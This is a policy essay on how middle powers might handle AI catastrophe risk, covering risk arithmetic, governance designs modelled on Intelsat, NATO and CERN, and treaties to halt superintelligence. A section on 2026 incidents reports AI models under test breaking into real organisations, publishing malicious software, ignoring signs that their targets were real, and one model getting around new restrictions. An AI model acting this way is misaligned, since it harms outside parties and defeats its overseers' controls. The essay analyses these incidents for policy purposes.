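Such a catastrophe could start in three ways. People could misuse the AI, the AI could escape its developers' control, or the race to build it could set off a war between great powers.

Cyberattacks have already shown how misuse spreads. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that in 2017 a self-spreading program hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide and accidentally disrupted hospitals across England. Weeks later, a second program from Russian-backed hackers did even more damage. Both used a way of breaking into Windows that the US National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret. AI now helps attackers find such weaknesses themselves. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that Australia's cybersecurity agency issued more than 4,400 warnings last year, up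 80%, though AI was probably not the only cause.

Loss of control would be harder to prepare for. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as is commonly claimed, losing control of it would threaten even the superpower that built it. They also argue that it would bring such an advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, which is when control is most likely to fail. Competition increases the danger because a developer that stops to test its system may fall behind. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

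A rival might attack the leader's data centres, as the proposers of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction think, or the plants that make its chips. Most of those plants are in Taiwan, so the war could begin on a middle power's territory. Rendall and colleagues describe less deliberate routes to war. Governments can't measure AI as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack had already weakened its forces. A state falling behind might also let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

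Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of AI. A middle power won't win the race, though it may care a great deal which superpower does. It is fully exposed to the dangers of war and loss of control but has almost no say over either.

### How much risk is worth taking

A simple calculation shows why the leader and other countries might disagree about risk even if they trusted the same experts. If AI brings a country a gain G when all goes well and a loss L when it ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance of catastrophe, the country comes out ahead on average when

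(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L)

If every country would lose 100 in a catastrophe and the leader would gain 50 without one, the leader breaks even at a risk of 50/150, or one in three. A country that would gain 5 breaks even at 5/105, or one in 21. At a risk of 10%, the leader would gain 35 on average, while the other country would lose 5.5. Twenty such countries would lose 110 between them, so the leader would still have reason to go ahead even though the world as a whole would be worse off by 75.

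These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real risk. The calculation also assumes that nobody else builds the AI if the leader stops. Suppose instead that a rival would build it with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that the leader would gain only 5 if the rival succeeded. Holding back would then give the leader an expected loss of 16, and it would do better to build the AI itself at any risk below 44%. The smaller country would gain 5 from either developer's success, so it would prefer the safer one.

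If the catastrophe could wipe out humanity, a loss of 100 may be far too low. With a loss of 10,000, the leader breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is about one in 200, and the other country when it is one in 2,000. Both should then be very cautious, but their break-even probabilities still differ by a factor of ten.

Sharing the gains would narrow the disagreement without making the AI safer. If the smaller country's gain rose from 5 to 25, it would accept a risk of up to one in five. A government negotiating for a share of the profits should therefore also ask about safety, because the money would give it a reason to accept more risk.

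### AI systems that broke into other organisations in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI models that companies were testing or training broke into other organisations' systems. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but they show that a developer's mistakes can harm outsiders.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected, and they broke into three real organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, where anyone in the world could have installed it, and fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour.

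At first Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They had ignored or misread evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete their task. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts at a simulated version of one task, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide their actions. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

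OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened security after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 September another model got around the new restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. By then OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some involving government websites in the United States and Australia (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026).

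OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and described its new safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 凤凰网 reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, but accepts that a more capable model might still break through these safeguards. The pause shows that a company will sometimes delay its work for safety while its rivals continue. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart, and other countries had to rely on its judgement.

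### What foreign governments learned, and when

The best-documented case involves Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released by the Australian government. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

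| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, though it had still not reached one organisation by 30 July |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January 2026 | August | By September |
| OpenAI agent in Medicare's website | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose that its agent had breached the country's Medicare website. OpenAI said it had not known about the breach until August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). That explains almost two thirds of the delay, but not the remaining four weeks. Australia also added some delay. Neither side found evidence that the agent had seen patient records, although the agent may have reached three other government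 systems.

Anthropic told the affected organisations much sooner after discovering its incidents. According to its July report, it also notified its testing partner and the software library. The report does not mention notifying any government, and it does not name the affected organisations or their countries.

Britain knew more than other countries about one incident because its AI Security Institute was doing the testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the internet on 4 August. A country with its own testers and early access to models can discover some problems directly, while other countries depend on what companies choose to tell them.

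Even published assessments can give outsiders too favourable a picture. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples left out of the public version, the only one most foreign governments would have seen.

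Australia plans to set up an AI regulator and introduce new safety laws in 2027. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that companies would have to disclose misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that reporting to the government is currently voluntary. The commitment may be weaker than it sounds, because the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting.

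The EU already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But its rules mainly cover models that companies offer in the EU, and the agent that entered Medicare's website was internal. National laws of this kind also work only if the company wants to do business in the country or has staff or assets there.

### What international law offers

International law limits the harm that a state may allow people on its territory to cause abroad. The classic case concerns a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide damaged crops and trees in Washington state. In 1938, an arbitration tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000. In 1941, it limited the smelter's emissions and ruled that no state may allow such fumes to cause serious injury in another country when there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

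In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned this principle into draft articles on preventing cross-border harm. They cover hazardous activities that are otherwise legal, including those with a low probability of disastrous harm. The state where the activity takes place should authorise it in advance, assess the risk, notify countries that might be harmed and consult them about prevention. As written, these duties are close to what a middle power would want from the United States or China.

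Governments have never turned the draft articles into a treaty, though some of the duties bind states through customary law. The articles apply only to harm from an activity's "physical consequences". A virus that escaped from an AI-run laboratory would probably qualify, but a cyberattack that stole data might not. The articles also let states withhold information that is vital to national security or would reveal industrial secrets, and this exception could cover most of what outsiders need to know about a frontier model.

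The duty to prevent harm requires only reasonable care, so a state can meet it and still cause a disaster. Courts would struggle to define reasonable care for superintelligence while experts disagree about how to control it. A middle power would also have trouble getting to court, because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Canada, by contrast, had agreed to the Trail arbitration. Compensation would be of little use after a catastrophe, and a lawsuit could not stop two great powers from going to war.

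A more specific rule covers nuclear accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify other countries immediately of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The notifying state must give the time and place of the accident and any data that would help those countries protect their people.

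No such convention exists for AI, and one would be harder to enforce. Sweden could measure Soviet fallout for itself, but other countries may have no sign that an AI company has lost control of a model. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. The nuclear convention also lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and governments would probably want the same freedom for military AI. Even so, an agreement to report AI incidents within a day would have given Australia several more weeks to protect its systems. A reporting agreement would not prevent the first accident, whereas treaties to halt superintelligence are meant to.

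### Would one careful leader be safer?

Some people reply that a decisive lead could reduce the risk to everyone. A developer that is years ahead can spend months testing a dangerous system, while one that is only weeks ahead may not dare to. Having fewer developers also means fewer chances for an accident or theft. If three racers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 27%. A single careful leader might reduce it to 5%. That is still slightly above the one-in-21 limit from the earlier example, but a middle power that had to choose would be much safer with the single leader.

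A large lead in AI might give the leading state more time to work on safety, but until that state has won, the lead might also give its rivals a stronger reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project or think they can still win. None of these conditions is met if the lead is large and visible and the rivals are well informed.

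A leading state may have several competing developers. American companies race one another, so an American lead over China does not by itself give any of them time to slow down. The US government would have to restrain or merge them first. Rendall and colleagues observe that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States might be able to slow down without losing its lead.

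Middle powers would also have to weigh safety against their independence. In the example above, having one careful leader reduces the risk of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. For a country that would lose 100 in a catastrophe, that reduction is worth 22. If the country would lose 40 by being dominated, it should accept the single leader as long as this raises the probability of domination by less than 55 percentage points. A middle power that was confident of the leader's care and restraint could reasonably accept. After the incidents of 2026, it would have good reason to ask for its own inspectors first.

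## Giving allies a share in governing a US-led AGI project

Inspectors could warn a middle power that an American AGI project had become dangerous, but they could not stop the project. Some researchers therefore propose giving allies votes in the project, a share of its profits and physical control over some of its equipment.

The United States might agree to share governance partly to spread the cost. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Partners could also promise steady supplies of chips and chipmaking machines in exchange for a seat in the project. Foreign researchers might work more willingly for an allied project than for one that left their own countries powerless. Governments with a stake in the project would have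 less reason to sabotage it or start a rival, and other countries might find its rules easier to accept.

Partners would want access to the best models and a say in how the project used them. Their votes could also protect Americans, because a president who wanted to use AGI against political opponents might first need the consent of foreign governments.

### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

The United States has shared control of an important technology in this way before, through the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat). Intelsat built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommend it as a model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

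In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also impress developing countries. He didn't want to leave the field to AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, whose planned network would mainly have served rich countries. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements creating Intelsat. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

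The United States could have built the network alone. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the allies had signed anything. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They still got a share in governing Intelsat, because imposing an American system on everyone would have been poor propaganda. Washington also needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory.

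Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the network. The United States started with about 61% of the votes, or 60.1% by Forethought's count. Later members could receive at most 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below half. But on 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5 points from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points together, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, 8.5 extra points were enough for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, so Europe could delay them but not block them forever.

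In return for accepting American control at first, the Europeans got a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and gradually ended Comsat's management of the system. By 1996 the American share of Intelsat had fallen to 19%, still the largest, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

Allies gained a good deal from Intelsat. They earned returns on their investment, owned their ground stations and had free access to the project's inventions and technical data. The Cato Institute's *great satellite shootout* reports that capacity across the Atlantic grew by an average of 35% a year from 1965 to 1982, or roughly 160-fold, while Intelsat cut its rates a dozen times in 20 years. But American companies did most of the work. By 1972 the United States was providing 52% of Intelsat's capital, and American suppliers were receiving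 92% of the spending.

The United States also kept control of the rockets, so European members of Intelsat had a vote in the organization but could not launch satellites without American permission. From 1965, American policy was to refuse help with foreign communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build their own satellite, Symphonie, and asked NASA a year later to launch two of them. American restrictions on such launches helped persuade Europeans to develop the Ariane rocket, which later won most of the commercial launch market.

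American support for Intelsat's special position did not last. According to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), the United States began encouraging competing satellite companies in the mid-1980s. These companies complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and had immunity from lawsuits. Intelsat's own managers also found decision-making among governments too slow. In 2000 Congress passed a law calling for privatisation, and in July 2001 Intelsat, which by then had 148 member countries, transferred its satellites to a private company. MacAskill and Hadshar add that the end of the Cold War had made satellites much less important to the United States as a way of winning friends.

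### An "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's 2026 plan would let the United States run the project day to day and give its partners influence over a few important decisions. He is tentative about the plan, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this research as work in progress that Forethought does not plan to continue.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, so the ally with perhaps the strongest bargaining position would not get a founder's rights. France and India could invest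 but would not be founders either.

| Who holds the equity | Share | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders | 15% together | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10%, reserved for them | Not clearly stated |
| Other investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. For a $1 trillion training run, the eight partners would pay about $150 billion between them, less than a third of what Leicht thinks US allies would need to build their own frontier model.

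Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside the project without its approval. They would also have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not automate much of AI research. Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they respected the same limit and did not attack members. In return, they would receive cheap but restricted access to models, part of the profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude all other countries from trade in AI-related goods.

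Like Intelsat's first agreements, the treaty would be temporary. Members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Europeans accepted a similar delay in 1964 because they expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. An American lead in AGI might grow, and the partners would then have to renegotiate from a weaker position. They would do better to write the permanent terms into the first treaty.

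### Which votes would need allies

Most decisions would require a simple majority. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could pass these decisions alone, and nothing could pass without it. Major decisions would require two thirds of the votes, so the United States would need another 14.7 points. The eight partners would have 15 points in total, so if all of them voted with the United States, the total would be 67%, just above the threshold. If one partner with an average share refused, the total would drop to about 65%.

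That refusal might not block the decision. If other countries had bought most of the 23% on sale, the United States could get its extra votes from them and ignore its fellow founders. To prevent this, the plan also requires agreement from two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four founders could then block a major decision, however few shares they held. But the draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out this second requirement.

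The omission matters because the United States might reach two thirds of the vote alone. Shares owned by companies carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5%. The same could happen before anyone bought these shares, if only issued shares counted. Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a fixed number of votes in addition to the American ones. A similar rule for AGI would mean that the United States always needed partners.

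The treaty draft also determines how much the second requirement would protect.

| Decision | Rule | Could the United States decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the company that develops AGI | Two thirds | No, with the founders' requirement |
| Limits on the values and loyalties trained into the AI | Two thirds | No, with the founders' requirement |
| Deployment of a model or release of its parameters | Two thirds | No, with the founders' requirement |
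| Transfer of the technology to private companies | Two thirds | No, with the founders' requirement |
| Membership disputes, enforcement and treaty changes | Two thirds | No, with the founders' requirement |
| Anything not listed, such as ordinary budgets and prices | Simple majority | Yes |

The list covers the decisions most likely to determine whether the AI would obey one country. Members would also need two thirds of the votes to adopt a policy on safety precautions for more capable models. However, the draft doesn't list the start of a new training run as a major decision, or say whether "deployment" includes use inside the project. If AI were speeding up its own development, the decision to use a model internally could be the most important one, so partners would want it on the list.

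### Physical control, and the example of NATO

Allies' votes would give them little power if the United States could take the model and ignore the results. The plan would therefore put half of the project's computing power in other founding countries and give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model's parameters and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock them.

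These measures have weaknesses. A model has to be unlocked while it is running, so whoever operates the data centre might be able to copy it. If one government can use the switches alone, New Zealand, for example, could halt the whole project over a trade dispute. Bostrom suggests a version in which each country regularly sends a coded message, and the data centres keep running as long as enough messages arrive. If the nine founders set this number at six, four of them would have to withhold their messages to stop the project.

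NATO shows how little control allies can have when they take part in decisions but the leader keeps the weapons. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a jointly run nuclear fleet, but it never went ahead, and in 1966 NATO set up a committee on nuclear policy instead. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, every ally except France belongs to the committee, which decides by consensus. The United States chairs the committee's senior advisory body.

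The United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to Majnemer (2025). Locks on the bombs prevent unauthorised use, and NATO describes American control and custody of them as "absolute". Allied pilots would drop some of these bombs in a war, so their governments could refuse to take part. But those governments could not use the bombs without American permission, or stop the United States from using its other nuclear weapons.

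Consultation still has some value because allies learn about American plans, can object early and have helped to shape the alliance's policy. A similar committee for AGI might have warned them before the suspension of access in June 2026. It would be much easier to set up than MacAskill's project because the United States would give up almost nothing. But a committee that agreed by consensus on general policy would not give its members a veto over a particular model.

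### Shares in AGI companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model he calls Open Global Investment, in which companies would develop AGI and foreign citizens and governments could buy shares in them. There could be one leading company or several, probably in the United States. The US government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies or single them out for punitive taxes.

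Bostrom thinks open global investment would build on property law that investors already trust, while a new international organisation would have to earn that trust. It would also include more people than a project owned by the US government, which would leave out the 96% of the world's population who live outside the US. Poor people would still have little influence unless governments or charities bought shares for them. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* estimates that companies could adopt the model within months, while an AGI version of Intelsat would take years.

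Owning shares doesn't guarantee much control. Bostrom allows for classes of shares with different voting rights. If foreigners owned 60% of a company through shares with one vote each, and its founders owned 40% through shares with ten votes each, the foreigners would receive 60% of the dividends but have 13% of the votes. Even with a majority of votes, they could not override American law. Foreign shareholders in Anthropic could not have restored access to its models in June, and would have shared in the lost revenue.

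American courts also protect foreign owners' property, and the constitution requires compensation if the government takes it. But compensation would protect an investor much better than a country that needed the technology for its defence. Bostrom replies that his model should be compared with other feasible options, and that international agreements such as nonaggression pacts could supplement it. He also intends the model for the period before superintelligence, not to settle how the world should be governed afterwards.

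### A CERN for AGI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a more equal arrangement. Member states contribute according to national income, but each has one vote on CERN's council. If MacAskill's nine founders adopted this rule, five could outvote the other four, and New Zealand's vote would count as much as that of the United States. Allies would have real power, but Washington would have a strong reason not to join.

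A CERN-style project would be harder to keep secret as well. CERN publishes its research and employs scientists from many countries, while an AGI project would have to protect models that could help people make weapons. The AGI project would also need enough money and chips to compete with private companies, unless governments forced those companies to stop. CERN's structure is better suited to joint research on AI safety, since members would want to publish most of the results.

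| Model | Who would vote | What could allies block? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments, weighted by investment | A list of major decisions | American control of everything else |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders | Company decisions, if they hold enough votes | American law overrides shareholders |
| CERN for AGI | Governments, equally | Most decisions | Little reason for the United States to join |
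| A committee like NATO's | Governments, by consensus | Shared policy, but not American actions | The leader keeps the technology |

### If the United States seized the project or left

Britain's experience after 1945 shows that the United States can abandon a joint project once it has the technology. MacAskill replies that if the United States left, it would lose the data centres abroad, and its partners could switch off the ones on US soil. The United States would also have less reason to leave than in 1946, because the AGI project's terms already favour it.

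If computing power was growing 2.5-fold a year, the United States could recover from losing the foreign half of the project's computing power in about nine months. American engineers might also have disabled the switches. The United States would be most tempted to leave when its partners blocked something it badly wanted, such as AI loyal to its own government. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could enforce such an agreement against a member with a decisive advantage, so the physical controls would protect partners best before any member gained one.

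### Security and the countries left out

More partners mean more people and buildings to protect from spies. MacAskill accepts this risk, though he expects government involvement to make security better than at private companies. He and Hadshar would limit full technical access to a few founders and give later members less. However, four of the nine founders are outside the Five Eyes. Even Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from American military systems because of export controls. Dividing the model's encrypted parameters would force thieves to steal several parts, but it would not stop someone from copying the model while it was running.

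China could join as an investor if it stopped its own frontier training. Even if it bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision, since that takes more than a third of the votes or four founders. China would have to trust a US-controlled project, and might well keep building its own AI. If it did, the project would have no monopoly and the race would continue. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. He prefers his plan to a UN project because he considers it more feasible and wants to give authoritarian governments less power.

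Poorer countries would have little influence. Half of the equity reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them, and the other half by population. India, with almost a fifth of the world's people, would receive about 1% of the project.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, reply that the United States would probably reject equal votes for everyone and might then build AGI alone. They also worry about support for authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Their most debatable argument is that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases representation by a factor of 100 million, while extending it to all 8 billion increases it only by a further factor of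 80. The excluded billions could reasonably object that this treats their exclusion as minor.

### The danger of a joint monopoly

Nine governments with the world's only AGI could dominate everyone else as thoroughly as one government could. MacAskill wants a monopoly, at least for a while, so that the project could pause for a few months without a competitor overtaking it. But he lists concentrated power among his main doubts about the plan, and is unsure whether the project would be better than well-regulated private companies.

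MacAskill and Hadshar argue that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than one country is. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to seize power, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or less than 0.2%. This figure holds only if the leaders' intentions are independent, but the same political movement could win elections in several countries at once. It also applies only if seizing power would take four leaders. Under the 52% plan, an American president would need no partners for ordinary decisions, and could try to seize the American data centres without a vote.

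A commenter on the essay proposed designing institutions to survive several failures at once, instead of putting everything under one project. Bostrom's model could do this if several companies developed AGI, but competition would leave them less time to test dangerous systems. Allies would therefore have to decide whether a single project or a continuing race was the greater risk.

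## The case for seeking international agreements before a decisive lead

MacAskill's project would still build AGI, only with more governments in charge of it. Some researchers want middle powers to use their leverage differently, to keep any state from reaching a decisive advantage, and they think there is little time left. Their argument rests on four claims:

- One state's AI lead may become decisive.
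- As that lead grows, middle powers have less to bargain with.
- Once the lead is decisive, nobody can enforce the leader's promises.
- An agreement made now could still bind the leader.

If all of these are true, middle powers should seek a binding agreement now, even at some cost to themselves.

### How well the argument holds up

A decisive lead may never emerge. The American lead in AI isn't clearly growing, and no one knows whether superintelligence would let a state escape nuclear retaliation. But for middle powers, even a small chance of permanent subordination justifies a good deal of diplomacy, though perhaps not an embargo sure to cause a depression.

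The claim that leverage shrinks over time is stronger. Suppliers of chips and machines lose leverage as the leader finds replacements, and limits on AI become harder to enforce. In a post on countries that refuse to sign, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, points out that better algorithms and hardware reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. If that number fell threefold every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 120 in four years, few enough that inspectors could easily miss the project. On the podcast High Variance, Leicht discussed why the time left to act may be a few years rather than decades.

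It is also hard to see who would enforce a dominant state's promises. This weakens the case for binding the leader now, because signing a promise early does not make it safer if it falls due after the lead is decisive. An early agreement helps only if it takes effect before then, either by preventing a decisive lead or by giving other countries lasting control over something the leader needs. The argument therefore supports limits on AI development, with inspections that start soon, much more strongly than it supports promises of future benefits.

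### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) predicts that without an agreement, both superpowers would race to develop AI. The paper assumes that AI takes over the main work of AI research, so a country's progress in every important field depends on how good its best AI is at improving AI. The country with the best AI would also improve fastest, so its lead could only grow. Both superpowers would race because they would see that second place means total defeat.

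The race ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world permanently, humanity loses control of AI, or the trailing superpower attacks the leader's AI programme before it is too late. An attack is more likely if progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide it.

Middle powers can do little about this alone. Amadori and co-authors accept that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by cutting off supplies, but expect it to build its own supply chain within "a handful of years". That would be very fast for lithography machines by today's standards, so the estimate depends on AI speeding up the work. They also think nuclear threats would not make clear enough where the limit lay, and would be too drastic a response to gradual progress.

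A middle power may then ally with one superpower and hope for the best, which is the Vassal's Wager. Suppose the patron has a 60% chance of winning the race. Suppose there is also an 80% chance of avoiding a great-power war, an 80% chance that people keep control of the AI, and a 70% chance that the victorious patron respects its ally's sovereignty. These odds are illustrative and not the authors' own. The chance of all four is

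0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.27

Multiplying the figures is correct if each is the chance of that step going well after the earlier ones have. It can mislead if the figures are overall odds and the outcomes share a cause. For example, a rushed race makes both war and loss of control more likely. If half of all possible races were careful, with a 95% chance of avoiding each disaster, and half were rushed, with a 65% chance, the average chance of avoiding each disaster would still be 80%. But the chance of avoiding both would be 66% instead of 64%, which raises the final result only from 27% to 28%.

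The definition of failure matters more. If the other superpower won without a war or loss of control, and had a 30% chance of leaving the middle power alone, the middle power's chance of keeping its sovereignty would rise to about 35%. If there were also a 50% chance that nobody ever gained a decisive advantage, and allies kept their sovereignty in that case, the figure would be 67%. The wager looks so bad in the model largely because Amadori and co-authors assume that the lead only grows during the race, but distillation and espionage could narrow it.

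The alternatives also need several things to go right. For a treaty among middle powers, suppose there is a 30% chance that enough countries sign, a 50% chance that they stay together, a 40% chance that both superpowers then join, and a 70% chance that inspections work. The treaty would then have about a 4% chance of success. For Leicht's proposed allied frontier model, the partners would have to pay, the United States would have to keep selling them chips, and the model would have to reach the frontier. If the chances of these are 50%, 60% and 40%, the proposal has a 12% chance of success.

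If a treaty attempt failed, middle powers could still fall back on the Vassal's Wager, but their patron might be less friendly by then. With these numbers, trying for the treaty improves a middle power's overall odds only if failure lowers the wager's chance of success from 27% to no less than 24%. How much the attempt would anger the patron may therefore matter as much as the treaty's chance of success.

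### A treaty that middle powers could start

Amadori and co-authors later designed a treaty that middle powers could begin without either superpower. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict the AI services they buy from non-members. If a country pursued forbidden AI research, all members would penalize it, first with tighter export controls, then with targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the group. A separate set of rules, such as MIRI's, would define how inspectors check AI development.

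In extreme cases, treaty members could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and use force in self-defence. The legal basis for this is weak, because the United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. A group of countries also can't remove the Charter's protection from a state that never signed their treaty.

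The treaty would take effect once its signatories together had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could sign without giving up much or immediately provoking a superpower. The table applies the two thresholds using rounded International Monetary Fund and United Nations figures for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Enough to start? |
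|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same six, with Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria | 35% | Just under 20% | No, narrowly |
| The same six, with India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria | 9% | 28% | No |

Rich democracies easily meet the GDP threshold but have less than half the required population. They would have to recruit either India or four or five other very populous countries. India could therefore ask for a lot in return, and its government would have to explain to voters why a country that is still fairly poor should restrict its access to American AI.

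The thresholds also measure the wrong kind of strength. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could stop most advanced chip production, but together they have less than 3% of the world's people. The EU and India could bring the treaty into force even if Taiwan and South Korea didn't join, and Taiwan's diplomatic status might keep it from signing. A threshold based on shares of the chip supply chain would better measure whether the coalition could slow anyone's AI development.

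Amadori and co-authors expect the treaty to gain momentum, because every new member makes it more expensive to stay outside. One superpower might eventually join to isolate the other. They admit that this depends on timing, because a government that believes superintelligence is close may accept enormous economic losses for a chance at total victory.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

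In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI propose that the United States and China lead a halt to superintelligence development until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Countries could keep using today's AI, but the agreement would limit the total computation used to train a new model.

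| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

MIRI's upper limit on training is very strict. It would prohibit training another model like DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. California's legal definition of a frontier model starts at 100 times MIRI's limit, and MacAskill would let countries outside his project go up to 1,000 times that limit.

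The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. If each performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, they would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but take two years to reach the prohibited level. Someone could hide only a small experiment this way. Since better algorithms could achieve more with the same chips, the agreement would also ban some AI research and have inspectors interview researchers.

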